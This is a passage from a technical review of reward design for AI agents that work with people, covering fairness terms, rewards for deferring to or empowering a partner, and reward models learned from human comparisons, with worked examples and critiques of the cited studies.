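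Participants saw the agents as McKee and colleagues had intended. In Study 1, the average warmth rating was 2.52 for the 45° agents and 0.75 for the 0° agents, on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Competence averaged 2.53 for the steady agents and 2.00 for the clumsy ones. Warmth was the best predictor of the choice in all three studies, even when the model also included the participant's own score. One participant wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character."

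Participants in the first two studies slightly preferred partners who seemed less competent, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. This may be partly because a skilled selfish agent takes more coins than a clumsy one, and participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. But the effect disappeared in Study 3, so it may not influence whether people keep a partner.

The choice to play on could reflect liking or self-interest. Under the rules of Study 3, a partner who picked up a coin of its own colour also earned the participant 2 points, so staying with a 45° agent could be the higher-scoring option. The warmth ratings have the same weakness as the ratings in Mayer and colleagues' game, since the same people gave the rating and made the choice within minutes. The study shows convincingly that people dislike a partner who gains at their expense, but it doesn't test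 whether they would prefer an agent with a fairness term to one trained on the team score.

This early result comes from one simple game with four agents. Some later papers extend the formulas in games between programs. Demir and colleagues' scaling is one example. Another is *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which combines concern for other players' rewards with concern for equality and uses agents with the inequality penalty as a baseline. Research on robots that share out work offers more direct evidence on how people react to fairness rules.

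### Guaranteeing a minimum share

A minimum share avoids levelling down because it sets a floor for the weaker player without penalising the stronger one. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies a minimum share to a program that chooses which of two people gets the next turn. At first, the program has no information about who is better. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by trying them.

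A standard method gives each turn to the player with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the player's average score so far plus a bonus that shrinks as they take more turns. The bonus makes the program try players who have had few turns, but in time a weaker player hardly gets a turn. Claure and colleagues therefore guarantee each player a minimum share of turns. For a minimum of 25%, they divide the game into blocks of four turns, reserve the first for one player and the third for the other, and let the standard method assign the second and fourth. At 33%, the method assigns one turn in three, and at 50% the players alternate.

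Suppose the stronger player averages 100 points per turn and the weaker player 60. Guaranteeing the weaker player at least a share v of the turns lowers the best possible average from 100 by 40v points, to 90 when v is 25% and 80 when v is 50%. Claure and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns efficiently, but their guarantee doesn't count this loss, because it compares the algorithm only with the best choices available in the turns that the minimum share leaves free.

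The experiment tested the three shares on 282 people, who played a shared game of Tetris in pairs. In each of the 30 turns, one player controlled seven falling pieces. The weaker players trusted the system more at 33% than at 25% (p = 0.037). Their trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but not significantly (p = 0.061). Fairness ratings didn't differ significantly between the three shares. Because the experiment tested several questions, one result at p = 0.037 is modest evidence.

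The expected drop in team scores did not appear. Scores did not differ significantly between conditions, and the median was higher when turns were more equal. Weaker players scored less per turn in the 25% condition, perhaps because they made less effort when they were rarely involved. If so, the calculation above wrongly treats a player's skill as fixed. But each condition had only about 45 to 49 pairs, and Tetris scores vary widely, so the study could have missed a moderate drop.

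### Dividing a job so that people want to join

Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, looked at robots that divide a job among themselves and a person. They give formulas for two kinds of fairness. With N teammates, the fairness of equal allocation for teammate i is

fᵢ = −| (number of subtasks) / N − (subtasks given to i) |

and the fairness of equal effort is

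fᵢ = −| (total distance travelled) / N − (distance travelled by i) |

Both are zero for a perfectly fair division and negative otherwise. The robots also try to be legible, which means moving so that the person can tell which part of the job is theirs. If two robots reach for the two leftmost of three balls on a table, the person can infer that they should take the third. The robots choose the plan that maximizes fairness plus the probability that the person infers their part correctly.

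In the first of two online studies, 50 people watched teams in two simulated tasks and chose which they would rather join. In a task where agents chase targets, they chose legible teams over purely efficient ones 111 times out of 150. In the second study, another 50 people chose between legible teams and teams that were both legible and fair. In a version of Overcooked, where fairness meant equal numbers of subtasks, 77% of choices went to the fair team. In the chasing task, where fairness meant equal distances, 47% did, about what chance would produce.

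Eleven people then cleared tennis balls off a table with two robot arms. This time they preferred the fair team under both definitions (p < 0.001). Habibian and Losey suggest that fairness matters more to people who take part than to people who watch. A simpler explanation is that people may have preferred less work, since the unfair teams asked them to fetch two balls or the farthest one, while the fair teams asked for one ball or the nearest one. To separate the two explanations, the robots would also have to offer a plan in which the person does less than a fair share. Habibian and Losey call the fair plans "potentially inefficient" but give no figures for the time lost.

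### Fair and Efficient algorithms compared

Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, measured how fairness affects efficiency. In their virtual bakery, a simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating jobs, either easy (letter cookies) or hard (square cookies), to a participant and a teammate. The teammate was a program, but participants believed it was a person in the next room. Each player had scores from 0 to 1 for ability and preference on each kind of job, based on practice rounds and a survey.

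The Efficient algorithm gives jobs to whoever does them best. The Fair algorithm tries to equalise the players' contributions, counting each job by the player's ability at it, and does the same for preferences. This can give a player the job they are worse at. Suppose Ana's ability is 0.9 on letters and 0.3 on squares, and Ben's is 0.6 and 0.2. If Ana does letters and Ben does squares, their contributions are 0.9 and 0.2. Swapping makes the contributions more equal, at 0.3 and 0.6, but Ana then does the job she is worse at and the total falls from 1.1 to 0.9.

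Six people tried both algorithms and gave the Fair one an average fairness rating of 3.33 out of 7, where Chang and colleagues' formula had predicted 7. The most capable players wanted to do what they were good at. Chang and colleagues therefore switched to a rule from equity theory, which holds that people should receive rewards in proportion to what they bring. Here the reward is work that a player enjoys, so someone with twice the total ability should get twice as much of it. Their Fair-Efficient algorithm gives efficiency a weight of 70% and this rule 30%. Seven other people compared it with the Efficient algorithm.

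| | Efficient, first study | Fair | Efficient, second study | Fair-Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies completed per team | 24.55 | 19.23 | 16.30 | 14.45 |
| Overall fairness (1 to 7) | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fairness about abilities | 4.00 | 3.67 | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Fairness about preferences | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.71 | 5.14 |

The Fair algorithm reduced the number of cookies by 22% and the Fair-Efficient algorithm by 11%. They raised overall fairness by 0.66 points in the first study and 0.14 in the second. The only large gain was in how well the robot took preferences into account. Of the four people asked which robot they would work with next time, two chose each.

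The two studies had only six and seven participants, so Chang and colleagues rightly ran no significance tests, and the percentages are rough. The Efficient session also came first, so practice may have raised the later scores and made the loss in score look smaller. All seven people in the second study were the more capable member of their team, so the study doesn't show what the weaker member would think. Chang and colleagues also drew on the Tetris study when they designed the new reward, but they describe that study's minimum shares as maximums.

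### When the partner's idea of fairness changes

These formulas are all fixed before the game begins, but people may change their minds about what is fair as they play. Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, with 40 people who played Space Invaders against a robot. A second robot, Nao, shot enemies on behalf of either player. In one two-minute round, it divided its help equally. In two others, it helped only one player for either the first or the second minute and helped both equally for the rest. Participants then watched a recording of each round and rated Nao's fairness towards them at three points, from 1 to 5.

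When the unequal help came first, the average rating fell from 2.88 at the start to 1.92 after one minute, and was 2.22 at the end. When it came second, the rating rose from 2.82 at the start to 3.28 after one minute, then fell to 1.82 at the end. These ratings followed events, but participants' ratings of the whole round were almost identical for both orders, at 1.60 and 1.63, compared with 3.48 for the round with equal help.

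This objection to fixed formulas is weaker than it first appears. With a fading running total, like the one in Hughes and colleagues' penalty, the gap would also grow during the unequal minute and shrink afterwards. Both rounds had the same total amount of unequal help and the same overall ratings. Participants also gave their ratings after the round, when they already knew how it had ended.

The reasons people see behind a division are harder to write into a formula. When Nao favoured the other robot, 23% of participants' explanations mentioned bias, compared with 11% when it favoured them. In the Tetris study, one player who received fewer turns thought the system had judged the other player to be much better, so "they deserved to play more pieces than myself". Another player found the same kind of treatment understandable but still unfair. A formula based on points and turns would give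 both players' games the same value if their points and turns were the same.

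## How can an agent be rewarded for letting its partner lead?

A fairness term compares how much each partner does or receives, but it doesn't measure who makes the decisions. A person and an agent can each carry six onions while the agent chooses every pot and the order of every job. To reward deference, meaning giving way to the partner's plan or leaving a decision to the partner, a designer has to measure something else. Researchers have tried rewards with three different aims.

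| Aim | Example of a reward term | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the partner's way | −1 each time the agent takes an onion that the partner was walking towards | A way to tell what the partner is heading for |
| Help the partner reach personal goals | +1 each time the partner serves a dish, if the partner enjoys serving | A list of the partner's goals |
| Keep the partner's options open | The number of different outcomes the partner could bring about, on a logarithmic scale | A model of what the partner's actions can lead to |

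The Omit and Divide agents in Mayer and colleagues' arena game followed rules that kept them out of the person's way. An agent that learned from a penalty instead could stay out of the way by standing in a corner for the whole game, so most research has tried to reward active help.

### Paying the agent for its partner's success

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) rewarded an agent for helping people reach their own goals. They worked at the games company Tencent and used *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. They started from Wukong, an agent that had learned only to win and plays about as well as the top 1% of players.

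Gao and colleagues first asked 30 experienced players what they hoped to achieve in a game. A high MVP score, which rates a player's individual performance, got more votes than winning. The other popular goals were taking part in team fights, producing highlights such as double kills, and collecting resources. The researchers turned the four goals other than winning into a reward for the partner, with values such as 1 point for a kill, −1 for a death and 2 for a highlight.

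The obvious method is to add the partner's return, weighted by α, to the task return. Gao and colleagues trained an agent this way, and its partner was a program that imitates strong human players. The partner did better on all four personal goals, but the team won far fewer games. The agent followed its partner around for the whole game and neglected its own work.

Gao and colleagues put this down to a problem of credit. The partner would have scored many of those points without help, but the agent receives reward for all of them, even if it only tagged along. Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), tries to pay the agent only for the difference it makes:

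1. The original agent plays many games with the stand-in partner. A network learns from these games to predict the partner's return from any state s. This prediction, V₀(s), is the baseline.
2. A copy of the agent then trains with the same partner. The human gain of an action is the partner's actual return from that point on, minus the baseline: Δ = G_partner − V₀(s).
3. Another network learns the average gain in each state, Δ̂(s), counting only gains above zero.
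4. Training combines two advantages. An advantage is the amount by which an action turned out better than a reference value for that state, and training makes actions with a higher advantage more likely. The combined advantage is [G_task − V_task(s)] + α · [Δ − Δ̂(s)].

In half of the training games, all the players are agents and the helping mode is off, which preserves the agent's skill at winning. Gao and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulated games with each agent. The RLHG agent improved the partner's results on most personal goals more than the direct method did. It also followed the partner less and won only slightly fewer games than Wukong.

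### Does the baseline explain the difference?

The simulated results are clear, but the explanation for them is doubtful. The direct method also subtracts a prediction of the partner's return, so on average its agent gets no credit for points that the partner was going to score anyway. RLHG subtracts a different number, V₀(s) + Δ̂(s). Both numbers depend on the state and not on the agent's action, and subtracting any such number b(s) leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. Its contribution to the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, is

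Σₐ π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · b(s) = b(s) · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so training can't make every action more likely at once, and only the differences between actions matter.

Suppose the agent has four actions, all currently equally likely, and V₀(s) is 10. The last three columns show the advantage of each action for the partner.

| Agent's action | Partner's return | Direct method | RLHG | RLHG with a filter |
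|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heals the partner | 14 | +3.25 | +1 | +1 |
| Guards the partner | 12 | +1.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Follows without helping | 10 | −0.75 | −3 | 0 |
| Takes the partner's resource | 7 | −3.75 | −6 | 0 |

The direct method subtracts the average return, 10.75. RLHG subtracts 13, which is the baseline of 10 plus the average positive gain of 3. Every figure for RLHG is therefore 2.25 lower than the direct method's, and the differences between the actions are the same.

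The filter in the last column would change the direction of learning. Gao and colleagues say they filter out actions without a gain both when updating the policy and when training the network that predicts gains. But their printed formula for the policy update has no filter, and their detailed pseudocode applies one only to the gain network. If the policy update did have a filter, training in the example would discourage guarding, which helps the partner a little, and would do nothing about taking the partner's resource.

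The two agents probably behaved so differently for another reason. Training only approximates the exact gradient. The algorithm limits how far each update can change the policy, and it treats positive and negative advantages differently. Shifting all the advantages down could therefore weaken the influence of the partner's reward, much as a smaller α would. The direct agent's reward may also have encouraged it to stay with its partner, since an agent that never leaves can help in every fight and bring the partner more kills and highlights. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same settings and varied α only for RLHG. Training the direct agent with smaller values of α would show whether it can also help without losing so many games.

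### Choosing how much to help

Raising α improved the partner's results on personal goals but lowered the win rate. When α was too large, frequent losses also hurt the partner's MVP score. Gao and colleagues chose α = 2, which improved results on personal goals a lot and lowered the win rate only slightly.

Gao and colleagues also added a switch that doesn't depend on α. The agent already estimates how well the game is going, and they scaled this estimate to compare it with a threshold ξ. The agent helps its partner when the estimate is above ξ and concentrates on winning when it is below. It always helps at ξ = 0 and never helps at ξ = 1. Higher thresholds led to more wins and poorer results on personal goals. The switch is an input to the finished agent, so a designer can adjust it without retraining. The drawback is that players whose team is losing get the least help.

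### The test with human players

Thirty people then played 20 games each, some with Wukong agents as teammates and some with RLHG agents, without knowing which was which. Half were among the top 1% of players and half among the top 30%. Gao and colleagues left out the direct agent because it rarely won.

| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with RLHG | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
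| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

With RLHG agents, the weaker group did better on all four personal goals than the stronger group did with Wukong. Players also rated the experience more than a point higher on a five-point scale, even though they earned $5 per game and another $2 for winning.

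The test is too small to show how much helping lowered the win rate. The percentages fit about 150 games per agent in each group (52% is 78 wins and 46.7% is 70), which gives each difference a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, far more than the observed drops of 5.3 and 4. Pooling both groups gives a drop of 4.7 points, but the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 3. The simulated games are better evidence that helping lowers the win rate, because each agent played 10,000 of them.

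The ratings have a different weakness because players read, before they agreed to take part, that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. This was true of RLHG but not of Wukong, which had learned only to win. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect disappointment that Wukong didn't behave as promised. After each game, players also had to rate how much the agent had helped them with those goals, which kept the subject in their minds. The gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it, but people who expected ordinary teammates might have rated the two agents more similarly.

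### Keeping the partner's options open

RLHG needs a list of the partner's goals, and a designer often doesn't have one. Empowerment offers a way to reward help without knowing what the partner wants. It measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next:

𝓔(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here A is a sequence of the person's actions, S_T is the state T steps later, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. A cook who can reach only four tiles because a crate blocks the storeroom door has an empowerment of 2 bits. If the agent moves the crate and the cook can reach 16 tiles, the cook's empowerment rises to 4 bits.

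*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added this quantity to the agent's reward with a weight, c. The paper first tested the method with a simulated person in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four heavy blocks that only the agent could move. A comparison agent tried to infer the person's goal from their movements. When it considered only two possible goals and one was right, the person always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was not among those it considered, the person reached it in only 55% of trials, because the agent sometimes put a block on it. With the empowerment agent, the person always reached the goal but needed 4.8 steps. Empowerment is therefore most useful when the agent is likely to guess the wrong goal, and it slows the person down when the goal is obvious.

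Du and colleagues then tested people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A "copilot" agent could change the player's commands, but it couldn't see where the flags were. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues estimated it by simulating ten random continuations from each state and measuring how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people played 50 games with each of two copilots, which kept learning during play. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with a copilot that had no empowerment term.

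The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft. Players said this reduced their control over the side thrusters, but most of them could use the extra stability to steer better. They rated their control over the lander's movement at 4.7 out of 7, against 3.6 with the other copilot, though this difference isn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. An assistant can therefore override some commands without making people feel less in control. However, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that in recent experiments with assistive robot arms, more automatic help improved performance but could reduce users' sense of agency.

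The weight c has to be small. Du and colleagues used 0.001. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere but has no options left once it lands.

### Influence over things that don't matter

Hovering is an example of a general problem. An agent that maximises people's empowerment may get in their way, because people often reach their goals by giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) gives the example of a family who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent them from having the child.

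Empowerment also counts influence that is useless to the person. Suppose a control panel has two buttons, one for each of the two dishes that a customer might want. It gives the customer 1 bit of empowerment. Another panel can't order food but can set the lights to any of 1,024 colours, which gives 10 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment would install the second panel. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that such cases can be arbitrarily bad. They compare empowerment with a measure based on goals:

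power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, possibly discounted for delay, and the sum covers a list of candidate goals. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values give more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. The panel with two working buttons has a power of 1, because both probabilities are 1. The light panel's power is minus infinity, because both are 0. In simulations with random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The goal-based measure avoids the problem of useless influence, but the designer again has to supply a list of goals.

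Myers and colleagues reduce the problem in a different way, by counting only the influence that the partner's usual behaviour actually has. They call this effective empowerment. At each step, the agent's reward is

r = log P(future state | state, partner's action) − log P(future state | state).

Suppose the partner turns left or right equally often. If turning left always leads to a soup in the left pot and turning right to one in the right pot, knowing the turn raises the probability of the outcome from one-half to 1, and the reward is 1 bit. If the agent fills the left pot whatever the partner does, knowing the turn doesn't help predict the outcome and the reward is zero, which discourages the agent from taking over.

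Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees the partner a certain amount of reward. The proof assumes that the partner can eventually reach every state and that its possible goals are spread evenly over those states. The guarantee therefore covers the average over all possible goals, although a real cook has only a few.

Myers and colleagues tested the agent in Overcooked by pairing it with a program that imitates human play. In Cramped Room it scored 91 points, compared with 39 for an agent that inferred the partner's reward and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. But an agent that moved at random scored 69, so those two methods were weak baselines. Myers and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one trained on the task reward or test it with human partners.

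Every version of empowerment also requires choosing whom to empower. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes assistants that give one person more influence over the future and leave a bystander with less. This matters whenever an assistant shares an environment with more than one person.

### Stopping where the partner has a choice

An agent can also leave decisions to its partner by doing less. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies this idea to a language model that suggests the next piece of code while someone writes a program. Such assistants often start well but then go on to write a function that the user didn't want and has to fix.

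Ellis and colleagues take a finished program, cut it at a random point and ask a language model how predictable the next part is. They keep the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ p(continuation) < η

and train the assistant to write exactly that much and then stop. With η = 0.32, the value in their simulations, the probability of the whole continuation has to stay above 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60. The first three together have a probability of 0.90, but adding the fourth brings it down to 0.54. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the user. This method needs no ratings at all.

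The reasoning is that a person who types something predictable isn't making much of a choice, so the assistant may as well type it. However, not every unpredictable token is an important choice. A variable's name is hard to guess, but it usually doesn't affect what the program does.

In a test with 18 programmers, 14 (78%) said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained version that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Ellis and colleagues report p = 0.015, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.03. The programmers accepted 8.08% of the assistant's suggestions, against 6.18% for the untrained version, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But the assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long, so the programmers may simply have liked being interrupted less. In simulations where a language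 model played the programmer, the assistant led to more correct programs than versions that had learned to suggest a fixed 10 or 20 tokens, which is some evidence that the stopping point itself matters.

### Who makes the next move?

Some language models already decide when to involve a partner, without any special reward for it. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a model and a person in a maze, each with their own character. The team finishes as soon as either character reaches the exit, and only one character can move per turn. On each turn, the model can move its own character or give the person the move, either with a suggested direction (guide) or without one (defer). The instructions are to finish in as few turns as possible.

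| Model | Mazes solved alone | Moves itself first, when the model is closer | When both are equally close | When the person is closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 100% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 95% | 97.5% | 22.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |

The three models that could solve the mazes alone usually gave the person the move when the person was closer, and almost never otherwise. Command R, which usually got lost, involved the person whether or not the person was closer. How often an agent hands over control is a poor measure of deference, because a weak agent may do it at the wrong times.

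Four of the paper's authors played the human role in all 480 games. This doesn't affect the first moves in the table, since the model chose them before the person had done anything. But it means each percentage comes from only ten mazes, with four games in each.

No model deferred on a first move. When the models involved the person, they always suggested a direction. They could see the whole maze and the person could see only a small part of it, so withholding a suggestion would have slowed the team, and giving one isn't evidence that the models were reluctant to give up control. The tied games, where both characters are equally close, are more relevant to training because the person can make the moves without using extra turns, provided that they follow good advice. The instructions gave the models no reason to offer the move in these games, and the three capable models almost never did.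 Even a very small reward for involving the partner would favour offering it.

### When the partner is wrong

An agent loses little by deferring when its plan and its partner's are about equally good. When the partner's plan is bad, following it can lower the team's score and leave the partner dissatisfied too. In RLHG with a large α, for example, the team lost too often, which lowered the partner's own MVP score. Myers and colleagues describe a milder case in Overcooked. Their agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. They present this as following the partner's lead, but filling the second pot would probably have produced a soup sooner.

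Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, studied partners who choose the wrong plan. In their game, a person and an agent have to trap a moving target in a maze by approaching from both sides. There are two targets, and it is hard for a person to see which one they can catch more quickly, or whether one will escape down a side passage. The agent can calculate this. Nakahashi and Yamada compared three agents:

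- The supportive agent works out which target the person is after and helps to catch it.
- The explicit agent shows the person which target is best.
- The implicit agent shows its choice only by the way it moves, sometimes taking a detour to make its target obvious.

None of these agents has a reward term for deference. They differ in what they assume about the partner. The supportive agent assumes that people never change their target. The implicit agent assumes that people watch its moves, infer its target and may switch to it:

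P(target | move) ∝ P(target) × P(move | target)

Suppose the agent would take the upper path with probability 0.9 if it wanted the upper target and 0.2 if it wanted the lower one. An observer who starts out thinking both targets are equally likely, and then sees the agent take the upper path, should conclude that there is an 82% chance it wants the upper target (0.9 divided by 1.1). A detour is worthwhile for the agent if it makes this inference clearer, because catching the better target saves steps later.

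One hundred people took part online, and Nakahashi and Yamada excluded three who failed simple check tasks. Participants caught the best target much less often with the supportive agent than with the implicit or explicit agent. Those two didn't differ significantly on this measure, but participants felt they had more initiative with the implicit one. Only one survey question measured this feeling, and the explicit agent's screen was slightly busier, which may have annoyed people. Even so, the results are good evidence that an agent can correct a partner's plan without appearing to take charge, at least when there are only two plans to choose from.

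Whether an agent should lead or follow depends on how likely the partner is to change course. Suppose catching the better target is worth 10 points, catching the worse one is worth 6, and the team gets nothing if the two split up. Following a mistaken partner earns 6. Heading for the better target earns 10 if the partner switches, so leading is better if the chance of a switch is above 60%. If the worse target is certain to escape, following earns nothing and the agent may as well lead. A 2-point bonus for following raises the chance needed to justify leading from 60% to 80%. Even when the worse target is certain to escape, the bonus makes following better than leading unless the chance of a switch is above 20%. A designer can avoid this by giving the bonus only when the partner's plan is nearly as good as the agent's.

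That solution relies on the agent's estimate of both plans. Nakahashi and Yamada's agent knew exactly how the targets would move, while the participants knew only that the targets would try to escape. In most shared work, the partner also knows things the agent doesn't, so a confident agent may have the wrong plan.

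## How does an agent learn from its partners' ratings?

Designers can train an agent on people's judgements of it instead of guessing what partners like. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is best known for its use in language models, but researchers also use it for robots and game-playing agents. It changes how agents behave, but it is much less clear whether it makes them better partners, because the judges in most of these experiments were onlookers who rated progress on the task.

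### The training loop

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a policy that can already do the task, and record games in which it plays with people.
2. Ask people to rate the games, or to say which of two they prefer.
3. Fit a reward model to the answers.
4. Train the policy further to raise the reward model's output, while keeping it close to the original.
5. Record games with the new policy and collect fresh judgements, since the reward model has data only on how the old policy plays.

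*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) notes that repeating the loop can make training unstable when the policy and the reward model keep changing together.

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applies the first four steps to an agent in *Bleeding Edge*, a team game for consoles. The agent had to run across an island to one of three launch pads, which takes about ten seconds. After learning to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, it reached a pad in 56% of attempts. Training on 300 well-chosen human runs raised this to 89%, with successes spread fairly evenly over the three pads. The researchers then tried to make the agent prefer one particular pad. A program, rather than human raters, supplied the preferences, ranking runs by which pad the agent reached and then by speed, so the experiment shows how the procedure works when the feedback is free of noise.

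### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most reward models for comparisons use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. The model gives each game a score R, and the probability that a person prefers game A to game B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Suppose the model gives game A a score of 1.2 and game B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 0.69. Training then compares this prediction with the person's answer, using the loss

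L = −[y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A)]

where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If they chose B, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. The push on the two scores is also larger after a surprise: it is proportional to 0.31 when the answer is A and to 0.69 when the answer is B. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match people's answers as well as possible.

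Adding 10 to every score has no effect, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. If the answers are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Jelley and colleagues therefore had to penalise large scores, and they rescaled the finished model's output to run from 0 to 1. A designer who adds these scores to a task reward must do something similar, or the weight λ will have no fixed meaning.

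A reward model can learn from surprisingly little data. Jelley and colleagues' model predicted more than 90% of new comparisons correctly after training on about 100, and fifteen runs are enough to make 105 pairs to compare. It helped that the model reused the part of the agent's network that interprets the screen, and that the training comparisons were labelled without mistakes. Learning from human opinions about teamwork would probably take more comparisons.

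### Staying close to the original policy

A reward model may badly overrate behaviour unlike anything that people have judged. Designers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy, π₀:

J(π) = E[task return + λ · R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two policies choose. In a given state it is

KL = Σ π(a|s) · log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

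with the sum over all actions. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective multiplies each action's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent gives way in a doorway 10% of the time, and giving way earns 0.36 more than pushing through. With β = 0.1, the agent will learn to give way about 80% of the time. With β = 1, it will do so only 14% of the time.

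Jelley and colleagues tried this penalty and found they didn't need it, probably because they retrained only the last layer of the network. Another option is to keep training the agent to imitate people while it also learns from the reward model.

An agent that starts from an existing policy can't learn actions that the policy never takes, because multiplying a probability of zero by anything still gives zero. Jelley and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their agent learned to favour the left pad, but after a day of training towards the right pad, it reached that pad only about 40% of the time. It had almost never run there from the starting points on the right-hand side, so in half the games it had few successes to learn from. They solved the problem by first training the agent to imitate the top 20% of its own recorded runs, as ranked by the reward model. A cook that never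 waits at a doorway would have the same problem, because its partners could never reward it for waiting. The designer would need recordings of other agents or people who do wait.

### What is different about rating a collaboration?

A person who rates a game of Overcooked is partly rating their own play, whereas a chatbot's answer is entirely the chatbot's work. Suppose agent A deserves a 4 and agent B a 5, but a skilled partner adds a point to any game and a beginner takes one away. If the skilled player rates A and the beginner rates B, A gets 5 and B gets 4. If the same person plays with both agents and compares them, their skill cancels out. This fails if the person improves between the two games, so the order has to vary from person to person. It also fails if a fast agent delights experts and overwhelms beginners, because then no single score is right for both groups.

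People also adapt to the agent. Someone who has learned to walk around a cooking agent that won't move aside may rate it well, while a newcomer would not. Fine-tuning changes how the agent behaves, which changes how people respond to it, so the old ratings no longer reflect how they work together. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) treats this two-way adaptation as one of the main obstacles to using the method on robots that work beside people.

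Onlookers avoid some of these problems, since they can watch many recordings and have no work of their own to do, but they may want different things from partners. In Habibian and Losey's experiments, people who did the work themselves cared whether teammates travelled equal distances, but onlookers didn't.

### Dividing one verdict among hundreds of actions

A one-minute game of Overcooked has 300 steps and may end with a single rating. If every step contributed equally and independently to that rating, each would account for 1/300 of its variation, a correlation of about 0.06. Distinguishing that correlation from zero at the usual 5% level would take roughly 1,150 rated games, even if people rated with perfect consistency. Real games are easier to learn from because the same kinds of action recur, but one rating per game is still a very weak guide to which actions to change.

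Jelley and colleagues gave every action in a run the run's total reward. This works if good runs contain more good actions on average, and their runs were only about ten seconds long. A common alternative is a reward model that scores each step and adds up the scores, but comparisons between runs constrain only the total. If an agent blocks its partner in every disliked game and also uses the left pot in those games, the model can fit the ratings by giving a low score to either behavior.

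In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team got around the problem by collecting judgements of individual moments in each episode. In a simulated playroom, a person gave instructions, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub, and an agent tried to carry them out. Other people later watched five-minute recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. They made about 14 marks per episode, for a total of 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

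The team had found that whole interactions were too different from each other to compare. A mark allows a comparison between two moments of the same episode: if the rater marked progress between them, the later moment counts as better. The team fitted a utility U to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula and gave the agent a reward at each step of

r = U(next moment) − U(this moment).

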